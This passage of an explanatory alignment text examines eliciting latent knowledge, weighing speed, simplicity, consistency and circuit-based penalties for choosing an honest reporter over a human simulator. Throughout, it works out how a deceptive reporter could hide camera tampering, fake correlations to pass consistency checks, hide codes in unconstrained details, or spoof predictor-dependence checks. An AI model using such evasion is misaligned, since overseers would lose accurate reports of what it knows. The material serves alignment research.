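This condition is hard to meet because it compares the translator with every possible modification of the simulator. Suppose the plain simulator needs 10^12 operations, but a shortcut reduces this to 10^10 without changing its answers in training. The modified simulator is then ten times faster than the translator. Shortcuts like this might be easy to find. For example, if operators exploit the same five vulnerabilities in 99% of episodes, a simulator that checks only those does a twentieth of the work and makes very few mistakes.

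The hard questions also have to be common enough. Suppose that 1% of the training questions take 10^12 operations to imitate and the rest take 10^9, while translation always takes 10^11. The simulator then averages about 1.1 × 10^10 operations, which is still only about a ninth of the translator's average. Hard questions would have to make up about 10% of the training set before the translator had the lower average.

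Even then, a reporter that imitates on the easy questions and translates on the hard ones would be faster than one that only imitates or only translates, as long as it could tell the questions apart with little computation. With 1% hard questions, it would average about 2 × 10^9 operations. This might satisfy the weaker aim of finding a translation somewhere inside the fastest reporter. But a question about a perfect forgery would look easy, so the reporter would imitate a person and miss the forgery.

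A reporter can also save time by guessing. At a billion operations per second, a hard question takes 100 seconds to translate and 1,000 seconds to imitate. If λ is 0.001 per second, the penalties are 0.1 and 1. Guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question takes almost no time but is wrong half the time, so its average loss is 0.5. Translation then does better than guessing, and guessing does better than imitation, which is the order the trainers want.

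Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than their counterexamples to earlier proposals. They could not rule out a clever data set that would give the translator a large enough advantage. For a practical attempt, they suggest inputs that are as computationally demanding as possible for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what really happened. They don't have a great method for making these inputs and would rely on highly skilled labelers to come up with them case by case.

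### Making a false story fit together

Trainers could also give the simulator more work by comparing its answers on different inputs. For each episode, the simulator gives whatever answer would convince a person who saw only that episode. Suppose two episodes have nearly identical actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one of them. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that one, a person comparing the two has reason to suspect that it reports only what people can see.

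A *consistency check* tests whether a reporter's answers on many inputs fit together. To pass one, a bad reporter may have to compute the answers it would give about other episodes. If the trainers choose those episodes at random, the reporter can't determine which ones to consider, and the number of possible situations is exponentially large. Answering honestly might then take the least computation.

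Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it can't prove any claim that would take more memory than that to check. But suppose there are two provers who can't communicate, like suspects questioned in separate rooms. Neither knows what the verifier has asked the other, so they need a story that stays consistent under every combination of questions. In general they can't find a false one even in exponential time, so telling the truth is their best strategy for a much broader class of problems.

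The analogy shows that cross-checking can be very powerful, but it doesn't provide the checks. Complexity theorists can design the verifier's questions so that a false story is likely to fail, whereas trainers can rely only on inconsistencies that a person can recognize in answers about the world. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. In practice, people often choose the simplest of several consistent stories.

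If a bad reporter can always cheat, the checks help only if cheating is slow. Christiano and colleagues expect that cheating could be fast in some conceivable worlds, because looking consistent to a person depends mostly on the human's model, so the computation it takes might not grow as the predictor does. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some check would give the translator a large advantage.

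### A suspicious correlation

One check uses an example in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the security system stops them. The system's actions sometimes include an innocent-looking step, X, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly. The predictor has learned that X can corrupt the camera. When X occurs, it gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defense of the diamond 1%, so it predicts about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe on camera. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they give tampering and a successful defense a probability of 1% each.

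In this example, tampering and a successful defense are independent events, and the translator reports the predictor's probabilities for them. The simulator instead infers the events from the footage, in which the diamond looks safe half the time. A person considers tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations, so the simulator gives each a probability of about 25%. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage. Independent events with these probabilities would happen together about 6% of the time. Trainers can penalize the negative correlation that results from reasoning backwards from the footage.

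A bad reporter could fake a better pattern as follows:

1. It uses the human simulator to produce a first set of answers.
2. It looks for a feature of the current episode, such as X, that would make two of its answers suspiciously correlated.
3. It works out whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe in episodes with that feature, which determines the direction of the correlation.
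4. It changes its answers to push the correlation the other way, while still accounting for the footage.

In this case, the reporter could report tampering in 29% of episodes, a safe diamond in 29%, and both in about 9%. The diamond would still look safe in half the episodes, and the negative correlation would be gone. But the reporter would report a safe diamond 29 times more often than the predictor predicts. By adjusting its answers further, it could even look more consistent than the translator, because people are wrong about some correlations and the translator's answers show this.

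Most of this work depends only on the human's model. Step 3 is the exception, because the obvious method is to run the predictor on several other episodes that contain X. A single run of a predictor with 10^13 nodes takes at least 10^13 operations, 100 times what the translator needs. If the reporter had to do this, cheating would be much slower than answering honestly.

### A model between the human's and the predictor's

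Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reporter could use an intermediate model instead. If the human's net has N nodes, the intermediate model might have 2N and the predictor 10^12 × N. A mistake that the intermediate model reveals in the human's beliefs is likely to be real, and finding it doesn't require running the predictor.

In the invented example, N is 10^6, so the intermediate model has 2 million nodes and the predictor has 10^18. The translator reads 1% of the predictor's nodes, which takes 10^16 operations. Even if each use of the intermediate model takes 10^6 sweeps, or 2 × 10^12 operations, the cheating reporter can use the model about 5,000 times before becoming slower than the translator.

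A reader objected that such a small model would miss most of what the predictor knows. It might understand that repeated memory access can corrupt the camera, but not a much stranger hack. If the trainers checked many episodes with the stranger hack, the cheating reporter wouldn't know which correlations to fix. The translator would pass these checks, so the reader thought the trainers should be able to tune the penalties so that training selects the translator.

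A defender of the counterexample replied that the cheating reporter would do only slightly worse on consistency and would make up for it in speed and simplicity. To see what tuning would have to achieve, leave simplicity aside and suppose that both reporters match all the labels. Let I_D and I_C be the inconsistency scores of the direct translator and the cheating reporter, t_D and t_C their computation times, and μ the weight on inconsistency. The translator wins when

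μ × (I_C − I_D) > λ × (t_D − t_C).

If the translator is more consistent, then for any particular predictor, a large enough μ makes the translator win. But t_D can grow without limit as the predictor grows, so no single value of μ works for all predictors.

The defender mentioned ranking the penalties as a possible fix. Trainers would compare the reporters' consistency first and use speed only to break ties, so the translator could not lose by being slow. But ranking fails if I_C is smaller than I_D, which can be the case because people make mistakes about correlations. The reader agreed that a stricter consistency penalty would then only encourage cheating, even if the cheating reporter needed an intermediate model almost as large as the predictor.

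The reader and the defender still disagreed about how much the small model would miss. The reader didn't see why doubling the size of the human's net would fix most of the discrepancies with a model a trillion times larger. The defender answered that the largest model would not be that much better at prediction, and that even a vague guess at how the human's probabilities differ from the predictor's would correct most of the correlation. The most suspicious correlations should arise where those probabilities differ most, and the intermediate model would probably notice those places.

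That answer is plausible for common mistakes but weaker for rare, strange hacks, which are the ones the owner most needs to hear about. This weakness doesn't help the translator much, though. If strange hacks are also rare in training, the cheating reporter is penalized little for missing them, and training can still select it. The reader's objection works only if the trainers can find enough episodes that the intermediate model doesn't understand, which is another version of the problem of finding hard questions.

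The reader also considered a reporter that uses the intermediate model when it is confident that the model understands everything relevant, and translates otherwise. This reporter would need a fast way to tell when to be confident. The consistency checks would also cause trouble, because other episodes it had to consider might contain a hack that the intermediate model didn't understand, and it would have to translate those. If it could recognize the easy questions, it would save time by giving the intermediate model's own conclusion instead of adjusting a false story. The reader thought that such a reporter would be acceptable.

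The reader asked whether anyone had a counterexample to a check on which the translator always had the lowest expected inconsistency. The defender suspected that someone could extend the existing counterexample, but wasn't sure, and agreed that any concrete, workable check would be interesting.

### Burdens that do not grow with the predictor

In the contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could cheat by using arbitrary answers as a code, for example on questions where people don't know the truth. Requiring the answers to be consistent with each other would keep it from choosing each one freely, and could make hiding the code take far more computation.

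ARC's counterexample was a world with details that nothing else constrains, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The reporter can put its code there without contradicting anything. Trainers could avoid questions about the moon, but the footage can leave it just as open whether someone tampered with a camera. ARC regarded the existence of such details as a substantial extra assumption about the world and awarded prizes to proposals that only this kind of case could defeat.

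Other entrants wanted to recognize a simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behavior. ARC replied that a bad reporter could scramble its workings to hide the resemblance. Scrambling takes extra computation, but if simulation is much faster than translation, a scrambled simulator can still be faster than a translator.

Debate is another way to make imitation take more work. In one proposal inspired by Christiano and colleagues, several reporters that start out different argue about what the predictor knows and compete for rewards from a human judge. Direct translators should agree quickly because they all read the same facts from the predictor. Human simulators would have to settle on the same false story while defending it against each other's objections, including objections about suspicious correlations. The proposers expect simulators to take longer to reach a consensus,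 so they suggest penalizing computation time during the debate.

They report no experiment that tests the prediction, but describe how it could fail. Suppose that answering hypothetical questions, dealing with objections and agreeing on a false story each multiply the simulator's computation by 10. The simulator then needs 1,000 times as much computation, which makes no difference if it started out 10^20 times smaller than the translator. The debate also adds little computation if the simulators all arrive at nearly the same model of a human, since they would have few disagreements to settle.

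The two-prover result gives another reason for doubt. Its advantage comes from keeping cooperating provers apart, and Christiano and colleagues note that two such provers are much more powerful than two that compete. Reporters in a debate are not kept apart if they hear and answer each other's arguments.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two language models with the necessary information argued for different answers, and a judge without it chose between them. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% in simple baselines. These figures show that debate can help a judge find the right answer, but they don't measure how much computation the honest and dishonest debaters needed.

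## Charging the reporter for the predictor's computation

The human simulator works from the forecast footage, and an ordinary speed penalty treats that footage as free. Christiano and colleagues consider a variant that also counts the computation behind every value the reporter reads from the predictor. For each question, training then minimizes

total = answer loss + λ × (predictor's computation for the values read + reporter's own computation).

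Penalizing a reporter for the predictor's computation is meant to favor reporters that rely on values the predictor computes early. Reading fewer values doesn't save any time, because the predictor finishes its forecast anyway. The finished footage comes last, since the predictor needs no further computation once it has a forecast, so a reporter that needs the footage gets the full penalty. The direct translator needs values such as the diamond's location, which the predictor computes as a step toward the footage.

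### The screen that tears

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. Much later the screen tears, and anyone watching the footage can see there was a theft. People can label this episode correctly, so it can go into the training set, and both reporters answer that the diamond is gone.

The translator and the simulator reach that answer at different points. If the predictor works forwards in time, the translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator can't answer until it has determined whether the footage will contain a clue, because the human's belief depends on that.

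Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor's 10^13 nodes cover 100 moments, with 10^11 nodes per moment and one operation per node. The robber has left by moment 20, and the screen tears at moment 80. To answer a question about moment 20, the translator needs the first 20 moments, which take 2 × 10^12 operations, and then reads the 10^11 nodes for moment 20, for a total of 2.1 × 10^12. The simulator needs the complete footage, which takes 10^13 operations, plus 10^9 for human inference. Under the ordinary penalty the simulator was 100 times faster than the translator, but now it is almost five times slower. Even if it stopped at the tear, it would need 8 × 10^12 operations.

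The translator still needs fewer operations than the simulator when the predictor is larger. If the predictor has ten times as many nodes, the translator needs 2.1 × 10^13 operations and the simulator needs about 10^14. The ordinary penalty failed because the simulator needed fewer operations than the translator once the predictor was large enough. That no longer happens, because the simulator's total now grows with the predictor too.

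However, the main reason to expect the translator to be fast was that it could use the predictor's inference without that computation being counted, and now it is counted. The translator uses less total computation here only because the simulator needs more of the predictor's computation. If the question is about moment 100, and nothing earlier settles the answer, both reporters need all 100 moments. The translator then adds 10^11 operations of its own and the simulator adds 10^9, so the simulator again uses less in total. The translator's advantage therefore depends on training questions about events that the predictor infers well before it finishes the footage.

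### Early layers and random noise

One way to count the predictor's computation against the reporter is to attach an answering head, a small output component, to every layer of the predictor's network and prefer heads on earlier layers. A head on layer 20 can use only what the first 20 layers have computed. Christiano and colleagues also mention *adaptive computation time*, a technique that lets a network set how many steps it runs on each input. Some evidence from language models supports preferring earlier heads. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that simple classifiers on middle layers generalize better than those on later layers, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern.

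The penalty still has to count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which take no computation to produce, and rederive everything else. A human simulator could then work out the entire forecast, do the human's inference on it and incur no penalty. If the penalty counts both kinds of computation, rederiving the forecast adds the same 10^13 operations as reading the original, unless the reporter has found a faster way to forecast.

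Christiano and colleagues' more detailed version doesn't need to track which values the reporter reads. The predictor's forecast involves chance events, such as whether a robber turns up. The predictor records one possible outcome as a list of numbers, z, and computes the entries in order. Each entry depends on the earlier footage, the actions, the previous entries and a random number. These random numbers, together called the *noise*, are the only source of randomness in z.

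In this version, the reporter receives the question, the earlier footage, the actions and the noise, but not z, so it has to recompute any entry of z that it uses. To get the 1,000th entry, it may first have to compute the other 999. Late entries therefore take longer to reach, and a speed penalty on the reporter alone covers all the computation. The reporter would presumably need a copy of the predictor's parameters, or it would have to learn to forecast from scratch.

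In the sample code for this, the reporter can't recompute the z used in training, because the noise comes from a model that has also seen the footage that followed, and the reporter doesn't receive that footage. Giving it the footage would fix this, but the human simulator would then get without computation what the penalty is meant to make it compute. It would be better to find the noise that would lead the forecasting model to the same z, which should be possible if each entry of z reveals the random number behind it.

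### When the belief is settled before the truth

In the torn screen example, the truth comes first. But the order can be reversed, and penalizing a reporter for every further step gives it an incentive to look for such cases.

The reporter should stop once the expected reduction in its loss is smaller than the expected time penalty for continuing. Suppose λ is 0.00001 per second, the computer does a billion operations per second, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1. Computing 30 more moments takes 3,000 seconds, which adds a penalty of 0.03. If those moments would settle the answer, continuing is worthwhile only when the reporter has more than a 3% chance of being wrong if it stops now.

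The reporter can also reduce computation by looking for an argument that makes the remaining computation unnecessary. For example, it might run a rough, fast simulation that is only sometimes confident enough to give an answer. If this takes 10^10 operations and could save 3 × 10^12, it reduces total computation on average when it works more than once in 300 attempts.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a robber who is very competent and very cautious:

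1. By moment 10, the robber has tampered with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place.
2. The robber will take the diamond only if nobody will ever find a clue. Whether that is possible becomes clear at moment 40.
3. If the theft goes ahead, the footage shows the diamond and people believe it is safe.
4. If the robber gives up, the footage also shows the diamond and people believe it is safe, this time correctly.

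At moment 10, the predictor has not yet computed whether there will be a theft, but it is already clear what people will believe. An honest reporter continues to moment 40, which takes 4.1 × 10^12 operations including its own reading. A bad reporter can stop at moment 10, after about 10^12 operations, and answer that the diamond is safe. It is about four times as fast, but it gives the wrong answer whenever the robber succeeds.

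The honest reporter answers that the diamond is in the room only when it has an argument that it is. The bad reporter gives the same answer when it has an argument that either the diamond is in the room or the human will believe it is. Any argument that is sufficient for the honest reporter is also sufficient for the bad one, so the bad reporter never waits longer for an argument and sometimes waits less.

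An even faster rule is to say that the diamond is in the room once the human is very unlikely to be very confident that it isn't. This works in training because trainers include only questions that people think they can answer clearly. If nobody will be confident that the diamond is gone and the question is still included, its label is almost certainly "yes".

Training rewards the bad rule if it saves time on questions where it matches the label. For example, the cautious robber might hack the camera but give up. People would correctly label the diamond as safe, and the bad reporter would get the right answer 30 moments earlier than the honest one. If one training question in 1,000 is like this, the average saving is 3 × 10^9 operations per question. Even if looking for the argument took 10^9 operations on every question, as much as a full run of human inference, the bad reporter would still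 be faster on average.

This can still happen when the person who planned a theft labels it, because the bad reporter can predict that person's beliefs instead. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists this difficulty, saying that a model may be able to predict what an AI-assisted human believes before it knows the true answer.

Unlike the original human simulator, this bad reporter never needs the finished footage, so charging for the footage doesn't slow it down. With the torn screen, it can answer at moment 20, as the translator does, because a reporter that knows about the theft can be confident that any label will be "no". It uses the truth or the human's belief, whichever is available first, so it is faster than a reporter that always uses only one of them.

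### Recovering the translation

Such a reporter contains a translation, because it has to recognize an argument that the diamond really is in the room. Christiano and colleagues give it as an example of their weaker aim, which is for the fastest reporter to use direct translation along with other tricks.

If trainers knew the tricks in advance, they could hold them fixed and search for the translation that gives the lowest total with them. The search would not select the human simulator if translation were part of the fastest strategy. The trainers could then remove the tricks and answer questions with the translation alone. For the cautious robber, that would mean removing the rule about what people will believe and continuing to moment 40.

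In general, though, the useful tricks depend on the predictor, the labelers and the training set, so nobody can list them beforehand. Christiano and colleagues suggest using *imitative generalization*, a method that searches for information that helps people perform a task. Training would look for the information that most helps people with AI assistance get the lowest total on the penalized questions, including a translation and any tricks. The same people would later use this information to answer as truthfully as they can. Because the information has to be in a form people can use, it may be harder to learn than a network that applies the tricks directly.

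Christiano and colleagues would still try the noise-input penalty in practice. They would train many reporters with different penalties and treat a plan as a problem if any reporter described tampering. A reporter that stopped too early would do no harm as long as another one reported the theft. But if the same shortcut saved time under every penalty, all the reporters could fail to report the theft.

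### Limiting what the reporter can read

Several entrants in the contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed limiting how many of the predictor's values the reporter uses, instead of penalizing the computation that produced them. If the reporter can choose values as it goes, the cautious robber example raises the same problem, because the reporter may need fewer values to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true.

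Trainers could prevent this choice by giving the reporter a small, fixed set of values for each question. That would work if the predictor always stored the diamond's location in the same place. But a predictor might keep a list of claims in its own internal language, with each claim's position depending on what it detected first. An honest reporter limited to fixed positions might then be unable to find the answer.

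Another proposal was to give many reporters different random selections of values, in the hope that some selections would allow translation but not imitation. Suppose translation needs 1,000 particular values and imitation needs only one. If each value is equally likely to be left out, and all 1,000 are included in half the selections, the one value that imitation needs is missing from fewer than one in 1,000 selections. Nearly every reporter that could translate could therefore also imitate. The proposal looks better if imitation needs about as many values as translation, since selections would then often allow one but not the other.

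### Picking a story at random

ARC's counterexample to the proposal to reward reporters for varied answers was a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a *random seed*, a number that determines a series of random choices:

1. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, and how likely each one is.
2. It takes some digits from the predictor's state and uses them to pick one of those worlds, with likelier worlds picked more often.
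3. It answers every question as if that world were real.

This reporter's answers fit the footage and each other, and they change with the predictor's state, but they don't reveal what the predictor knows. In the three-variable example, a person who sees the diamond in the footage gives theft a probability of about 0.2%. The reporter would describe a theft in about two of every 1,000 such episodes, and the digits that determine which ones might have nothing to do with thieves.

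Picking a story at random takes hardly any longer than human simulation. The first step is the inference the simulator does anyway, and many approximate inference methods already draw possible worlds at random. Reading a few digits adds almost no time, so wherever simulation is much faster than translation, picking a story at random is too.

Under the noise-input penalty, the reporter even receives its random numbers without penalty. It still has to determine what the footage will show, so the charge slows it as much as the simulator. But with the cautious robber, the reporter can determine by moment 10 that the diamond will appear safe, and it can select a story then.

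Translation, or at least a reporter that contains it, therefore has to be faster than every bad reporter that does equally well on the labels and any other rewards, so proving that translation is faster than human simulation is not enough.

Which reporters need ruling out also depends on the proposal. One entrant doubted that random answers would defeat a reversed design, in which a model learns to predict the predictor's internal state from questions and answers. Trainers would penalize the model's computation time and then infer which answer best explained the state. A random story would be less useful in this design, because the model would have to account for the state and not merely vary with it.

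## Combining speed with simplicity and other penalties

The fastest reporter may be a lookup table that stores every training question with its answer, without simulating anyone. With a million questions in sorted order, finding an answer takes about 20 comparisons, while the direct translator needs 10^7 operations even for the smallest predictor in the invented example. The table answers every training question correctly but can't answer new ones.

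A fast program can also fail to generalize in less obvious ways. Suppose a program models balls bouncing in a box, and in training the balls hit only their near neighbors. The program can save time by never checking whether balls that start far apart collide. It then makes no mistakes in training, but its forecasts go wrong once the balls mix. More varied training data would help, since the program would have to handle some mixing.

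Measuring speed differently doesn't clearly solve this. Trainers could penalize circuit depth, but searching a table of a million entries takes about 20 rounds, while the translator needs 24. One suggestion was to penalize the distance signals travel, so that the time to search a table grows with the cube root of its size. Searching a million entries would then take about 100 units of time, but the translator's 10^7 nodes would take about 215.

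Running time alone doesn't define a usable prior. A program can contain any number of instructions that it never executes, so infinitely many programs finish within any given time. If they all get the same weight, the weights add up to infinity. Something else has to limit the number of programs, usually the length of their descriptions.

### What the simplicity term costs

A table of a million yes-or-no answers takes at least a million bits to store, so a penalty on description length counts heavily against it. But the same penalty can also count against the translator.

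Christiano and colleagues at first thought a simplicity penalty might favor the translator over the human simulator. They reasoned that a translator has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, while a human simulator has to specify the concepts, all the relationships among them, a method of inference and a way to extract the observations. They also considered training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question, so that each translator would cover only a few concepts.

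The translator's description may get longer as the predictor grows, while the simulator's stays the same length. In the Game of Life, the translator has to contain the pattern of cells that makes up an object. An irregular object of 10^8 cells could take up to 10^8 bits to describe, while a person's knowledge of how it moves might fit in a few sentences.

One researcher who is mostly skeptical of speed penalties has found many terms that, when added to a simplicity penalty, help the translator more than the simulator. None of them has worked without the simplicity penalty. If the translator's description can be arbitrarily longer than the simulator's, any fixed advantage from the other terms will eventually be too small to offset the difference. The researcher thinks speed is another such term, helpful but not a full solution.

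That conclusion applies to the worst case. For a particular predictor, the outcome depends on how many extra bits the translator needs and how many bits its speed is worth.

### The exchange rate between bits and time

The original speed prior came from work on predicting sequences. In Ray Solomonoff's theory, a universal computer runs a program chosen by coin flips, and the probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer prints it. A program of K bits is chosen with probability 2^−K, however long it takes to run. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the theory gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a prior that gives such data less probability.

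Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant that gives a program of K bits and running time t a weight of 2^−K / t. Preferring the largest weight means preferring the smallest K + log t (with the logarithm to base 2), the same sum as in the proposed standard for knowledge. Let K_D and t_D be the translator's description length and running time, and K_H and t_H the simulator's. The translator wins when

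K_D − K_H < log (t_H / t_D).

A 100-fold speedup again offsets less than 7 extra bits. Making the translator 10^20 times faster offsets 66 extra bits, about enough to store eight letters. To offset 10^8 extra bits, the translator would have to be 2^100,000,000 times faster.

Schmidhuber's own version puts even less weight on speed. It runs programs in phases, and in phase i each program of K bits gets 2^(i−K) steps. Filan and colleagues showed that a program that takes t steps then has a total weight of 2^(−2K) / t, up to a constant factor. Because each bit of length counts twice, making a program 100 times faster raises its weight only as much as making it about 3 bits shorter.

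These priors disfavor the table. Under the first formula, it gains 19 bits for being 500,000 times faster than the translator, but it needs a million bits to store its answers. Filan and colleagues also proved that when a fixed rule generates a sequence in polynomial time, the number of mistakes either prior makes in predicting it grows only as the logarithm of the sequence's length. However, the theorem is about predicting more of the same sequence, and if the sequence consists of human labels, a simulator predicts it as well as a translator does. Trainers also couldn't use either prior directly, since neither can be computed in polynomial time.

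A penalty proportional to time gives speed more weight. Suppose training minimizes

total = answer loss + α × K + λ × t.

When both reporters match the labels, the translator wins if

α × (K_D − K_H) < λ × (t_H − t_D).

The ratio α / λ is the number of operations that adds the same penalty as one bit of description. Suppose the simulator's description takes 10^6 bits and the translator's takes 2 × 10^6. With the smallest predictor, the simulator needs 10^9 operations and the translator 10^7, so the translator has a lower total penalty than the simulator if α / λ is less than 990. If the table uses 100 bits to identify and answer each of its million questions, the translator also has a lower total penalty than the table when α / λ is more than about 0.1.

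This leaves a wide range of weights on computation time that work, and the range grows if the questions get harder. If both reporters took 1,000 times longer, the translator could have 1,000 times as many extra bits at the same weight and still be preferred. Under the logarithmic formula, it could have no more extra bits than before.

The range shrinks when the simulator has shortcuts. The simulator that checks only five common vulnerabilities would need 5 × 10^7 operations here, and perhaps 1,000 extra bits to list them. The translator beats this simulator only if the penalty for one bit is less than the penalty for about 40 operations. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* raises the same difficulty: reporters compete on how much they gain for the length of their descriptions, and the simulator could win unless trainers balance the penalties very carefully.

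With the predictor of 10^13 nodes, the translator is slower than the simulator as well as longer, so no positive price helps it.

### Counting gates

Trainers could avoid choosing how to weigh speed against simplicity by penalizing the number of logic gates in a circuit. If a program runs the same instruction a thousand times, an equivalent circuit without loops needs a thousand copies of the gates that carry it out. The number of gates therefore measures how much computation the circuit does and, roughly, how long its description is.

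A *circuit prior* favors reporters with fewer gates. It has no balance between speed and simplicity to tune, but the balance it strikes isn't necessarily right. The skeptical researcher saw no clear reason to think it was right for ELK, and no strong reason to think it was wrong. Another alignment researcher pointed out that a gate count doesn't account for how the gates are wired. It would favor a circuit with one fewer gate even if that circuit were ten times deeper and would probably take much longer to run.

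If each operation takes one gate, the circuit prior has the same crossover as the speed penalty. Memorization also remains a threat. A table that uses 100 gates per question has 10^8 gates for a million questions, fewer than the simulator's 10^9. Trainers would need more than a billion questions to make the table larger than a translator with 10^11 gates.

The skeptical researcher and a colleague still considered the circuit prior at least as promising as anything from the Alignment Research Center's contest. They first added consistency checks and called the result the *consistent circuit prior*. A simulator can pass the checks by imitating people on questions they can answer and using a made-up but consistent world for the rest. The researchers didn't expect this to need many gates, but any extra gates count against the simulator, so the checks can only help a translator that passes them.

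### Rewarding dependence on the predictor

They then added a term that penalizes reporters for working with many different predictors, which was another of Christiano and colleagues' ideas. A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by testing whether the 38th node equals the 187th, but those nodes could mean anything in another predictor. A simulator needs only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way.

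Christiano and colleagues' algorithm searches for the simplest alternative predictor that gives plausible answers with the reporter, then subtracts that alternative's complexity from the reporter's penalty. A translator gets a large reduction because no simple alternative works with it. The justification is that a translator's description includes how the human's model maps onto the predictor, and anyone who already has the human's model and learns this mapping also learns a lot about the predictor.

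A simulator can cheat by memorizing the predictor and answering nonsense whenever it is attached to a different one. It can detect a different predictor with a quick spot check, which adds little computation time. Memorizing the predictor takes a long description only if the predictor itself has one, and a predictor based on a few laws of physics might have a short one. The two researchers found a cheat with an even shorter description, in which the simulator memorizes only the predictor's size.

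Their *circuit distillation prior* is meant to prevent this. Suppose someone draws a predictor at random, with each extra gate halving its probability, and finds that a reporter gives the right training answers with it. The prior favors reporters for which this would be strong evidence that the predictor is the real one. The derivation uses these symbols:

- M is the real predictor, H is the part of it that models humans, and M−H is the rest.
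- f+ is the direct translator, and f− is the human simulator with its consistent made-up world.
- c(...) is the number of gates in a circuit.
- m(f) is the number of gates in the smallest predictor with which reporter f gives the right training answers.

The real predictor has a probability of 2^−c(M). All the predictors that work with f have a combined probability of about 2^−m(f), assuming that the smallest one accounts for most of it. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability that a predictor that works with f is the real one, 2^−(c(M) − m(f)). In gates, that is a penalty of c(M) − m(f). Adding the reporter's own gates gives

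c(f) + c(M) − m(f).

Every reporter has the same c(M), so only c(f) − m(f) matters.

The translator does almost none of the work of finding the answers. They have to be in the predictor already, in the form the translator expects, so the two researchers take m(f+) to be c(M). The simulator takes nothing from the predictor except its model of humans, so m(f−) is c(H). The translator then wins when

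c(f+) − c(M) < c(f−) − c(H),

which is the same as

c(f+) < c(f−) + c(M−H).

The requirement under the consistent circuit prior was c(f+) < c(f−), but the translator can now be larger than the simulator by as many gates as the predictor uses for everything except humans. With 10^13 gates in the predictor, 10^11 in the translator and 10^9 in the simulator, the translator easily meets this requirement. A translator that always needed 1% as many gates as the predictor would meet it for a predictor of any size.

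The derivation assumes that the simulator gets the camera footage separately, but in the vault, the simulator reads the forecast footage from the predictor. A replacement predictor would therefore also have to forecast well enough to produce the right answers, which increases m(f−) and reduces the translator's advantage.

### A smaller predictor for the translator

The translator may not need the whole predictor either. A replacement could simulate a human to get the answers and then write them into the predictor's format for the translator to read. If writing them takes b gates, the replacement has b + c(f−) + c(H) gates. When that is less than c(M), the translator wins only if

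c(f+) < b + 2 × c(f−).

The two researchers noticed this possibility and gave a reason to set it aside. They assume that writing answers into the predictor's format takes about as many gates as reading them out, so the replacement can be smaller than the predictor only if the translator is too. They also assume that the quality of a reporter's answers is roughly proportional to the computation used to produce them. The translator reuses inference the predictor has already done, so a simulator would need about as many gates as the predictor to do equally well. The translator would then be smaller than the simulator and would be selected even without the new term.

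The assumption about quality is doubtful, because if 10^9 gates are enough to match every label, a simulator gains nothing in training from having 10^13. In the invented example, the translator is smaller than the predictor but 100 times larger than the simulator, which is the combination the argument was supposed to rule out.

The result then depends on b. If writing takes 10^11 gates, as many as translating, the translator wins by about 2%. If it takes half as many, the simulator wins. Writing could be much easier than reading. To get the answer "yes" from a translator that searches the vault for a diamond, a replacement could put a diamond at one point and leave the others empty. The two researchers note that the new term still helps the translator in this case, by b + c(f−) gates, but that may not be enough for it to win. In the Game of Life, on the other hand, a replacement might have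 to write out every cell of the object.

The two researchers focus on the opposite case, in which the translator is larger than the predictor. The full advantage of c(M−H) then applies, but the translator can exceed the predictor by no more than the simulator exceeds its model of humans. For a predictor with 10^13 gates, this margin is about 10^9 gates, or 0.01%. They acknowledge that the prior fails if the predictor is small compared with the translation, but think this is much less likely when counting gates than when counting bits. A predictor that models a room atom by atom can have a short description, but as a circuit it needs separate gates for every atom.

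### Getting the reward without translating

The size check no longer works for the simulator. A predictor of c(M) gates is one of about 2^c(M) possibilities of the same size, so its size barely helps identify it. In the formula above, the check seems to succeed only because the formula assumes that the smallest working predictor accounts for most of the probability, which is false when many predictors of the same size work. The two researchers suggest padding smaller predictors with random gates so that a reporter can't determine their size.

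The simulator could instead compare the predictor's gates with a stored list. Each comparison takes at least one gate and makes the smallest working predictor one gate larger, so the two effects cancel. The simulator also needs some gates to coordinate the check and produce nonsense when it fails, which leaves it slightly worse off than before. Checking a short digital fingerprint of the predictor doesn't help either, because each bit of the fingerprint excludes only about as much as one gate does.

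The simulator benefits only if it has a check that identifies M−H using fewer gates than M−H contains. This seems impossible if the check has to look at every gate, but the check might instead test the results of some computations, which would constrain the gates that produced them. No such check could exist if the gates were random, but the two researchers assume that training found the predictor with the shortest description that fits the data, so the gates aren't random.

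That assumption also rules out a check with a shorter description than M−H, because "the smallest circuit that passes this check" would then be a shorter description of M−H. The check therefore needs fewer gates than M−H but a longer description. The two researchers think this would be hard to achieve but can't rule it out. Real training also doesn't always find the shortest description.

If a check with k gates exists, the translator's advantage falls from c(M−H) to k. If k is 10^10, the 10^11-gate translator would lose to the 10^9-gate simulator.

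The new term also discourages memorized answers, because a reporter that stores something it could have read from the predictor depends less on the predictor and so gets a smaller reward. The two researchers expect reporters to generalize better as a result, but they left the training method for later work. They suggest starting with distillation (training one model to reproduce another), because the new term roughly measures how hard it is to reproduce the predictor given a reporter that works with it.

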